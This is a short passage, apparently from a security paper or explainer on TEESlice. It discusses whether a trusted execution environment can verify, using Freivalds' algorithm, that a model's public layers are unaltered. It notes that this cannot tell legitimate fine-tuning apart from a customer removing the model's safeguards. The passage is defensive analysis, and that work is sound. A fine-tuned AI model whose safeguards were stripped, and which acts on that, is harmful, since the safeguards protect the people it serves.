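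The TEE could instead check that the public layers are unaltered. TEESlice already uses Freivalds' algorithm to check the graphics processor's arithmetic, and the same check would usually expose a changed weight matrix. But rejecting every change would also block legitimate fine-tuning, and the TEE cannot determine from the weights alone whether a customer has trained the model on law or removed its safeguards.
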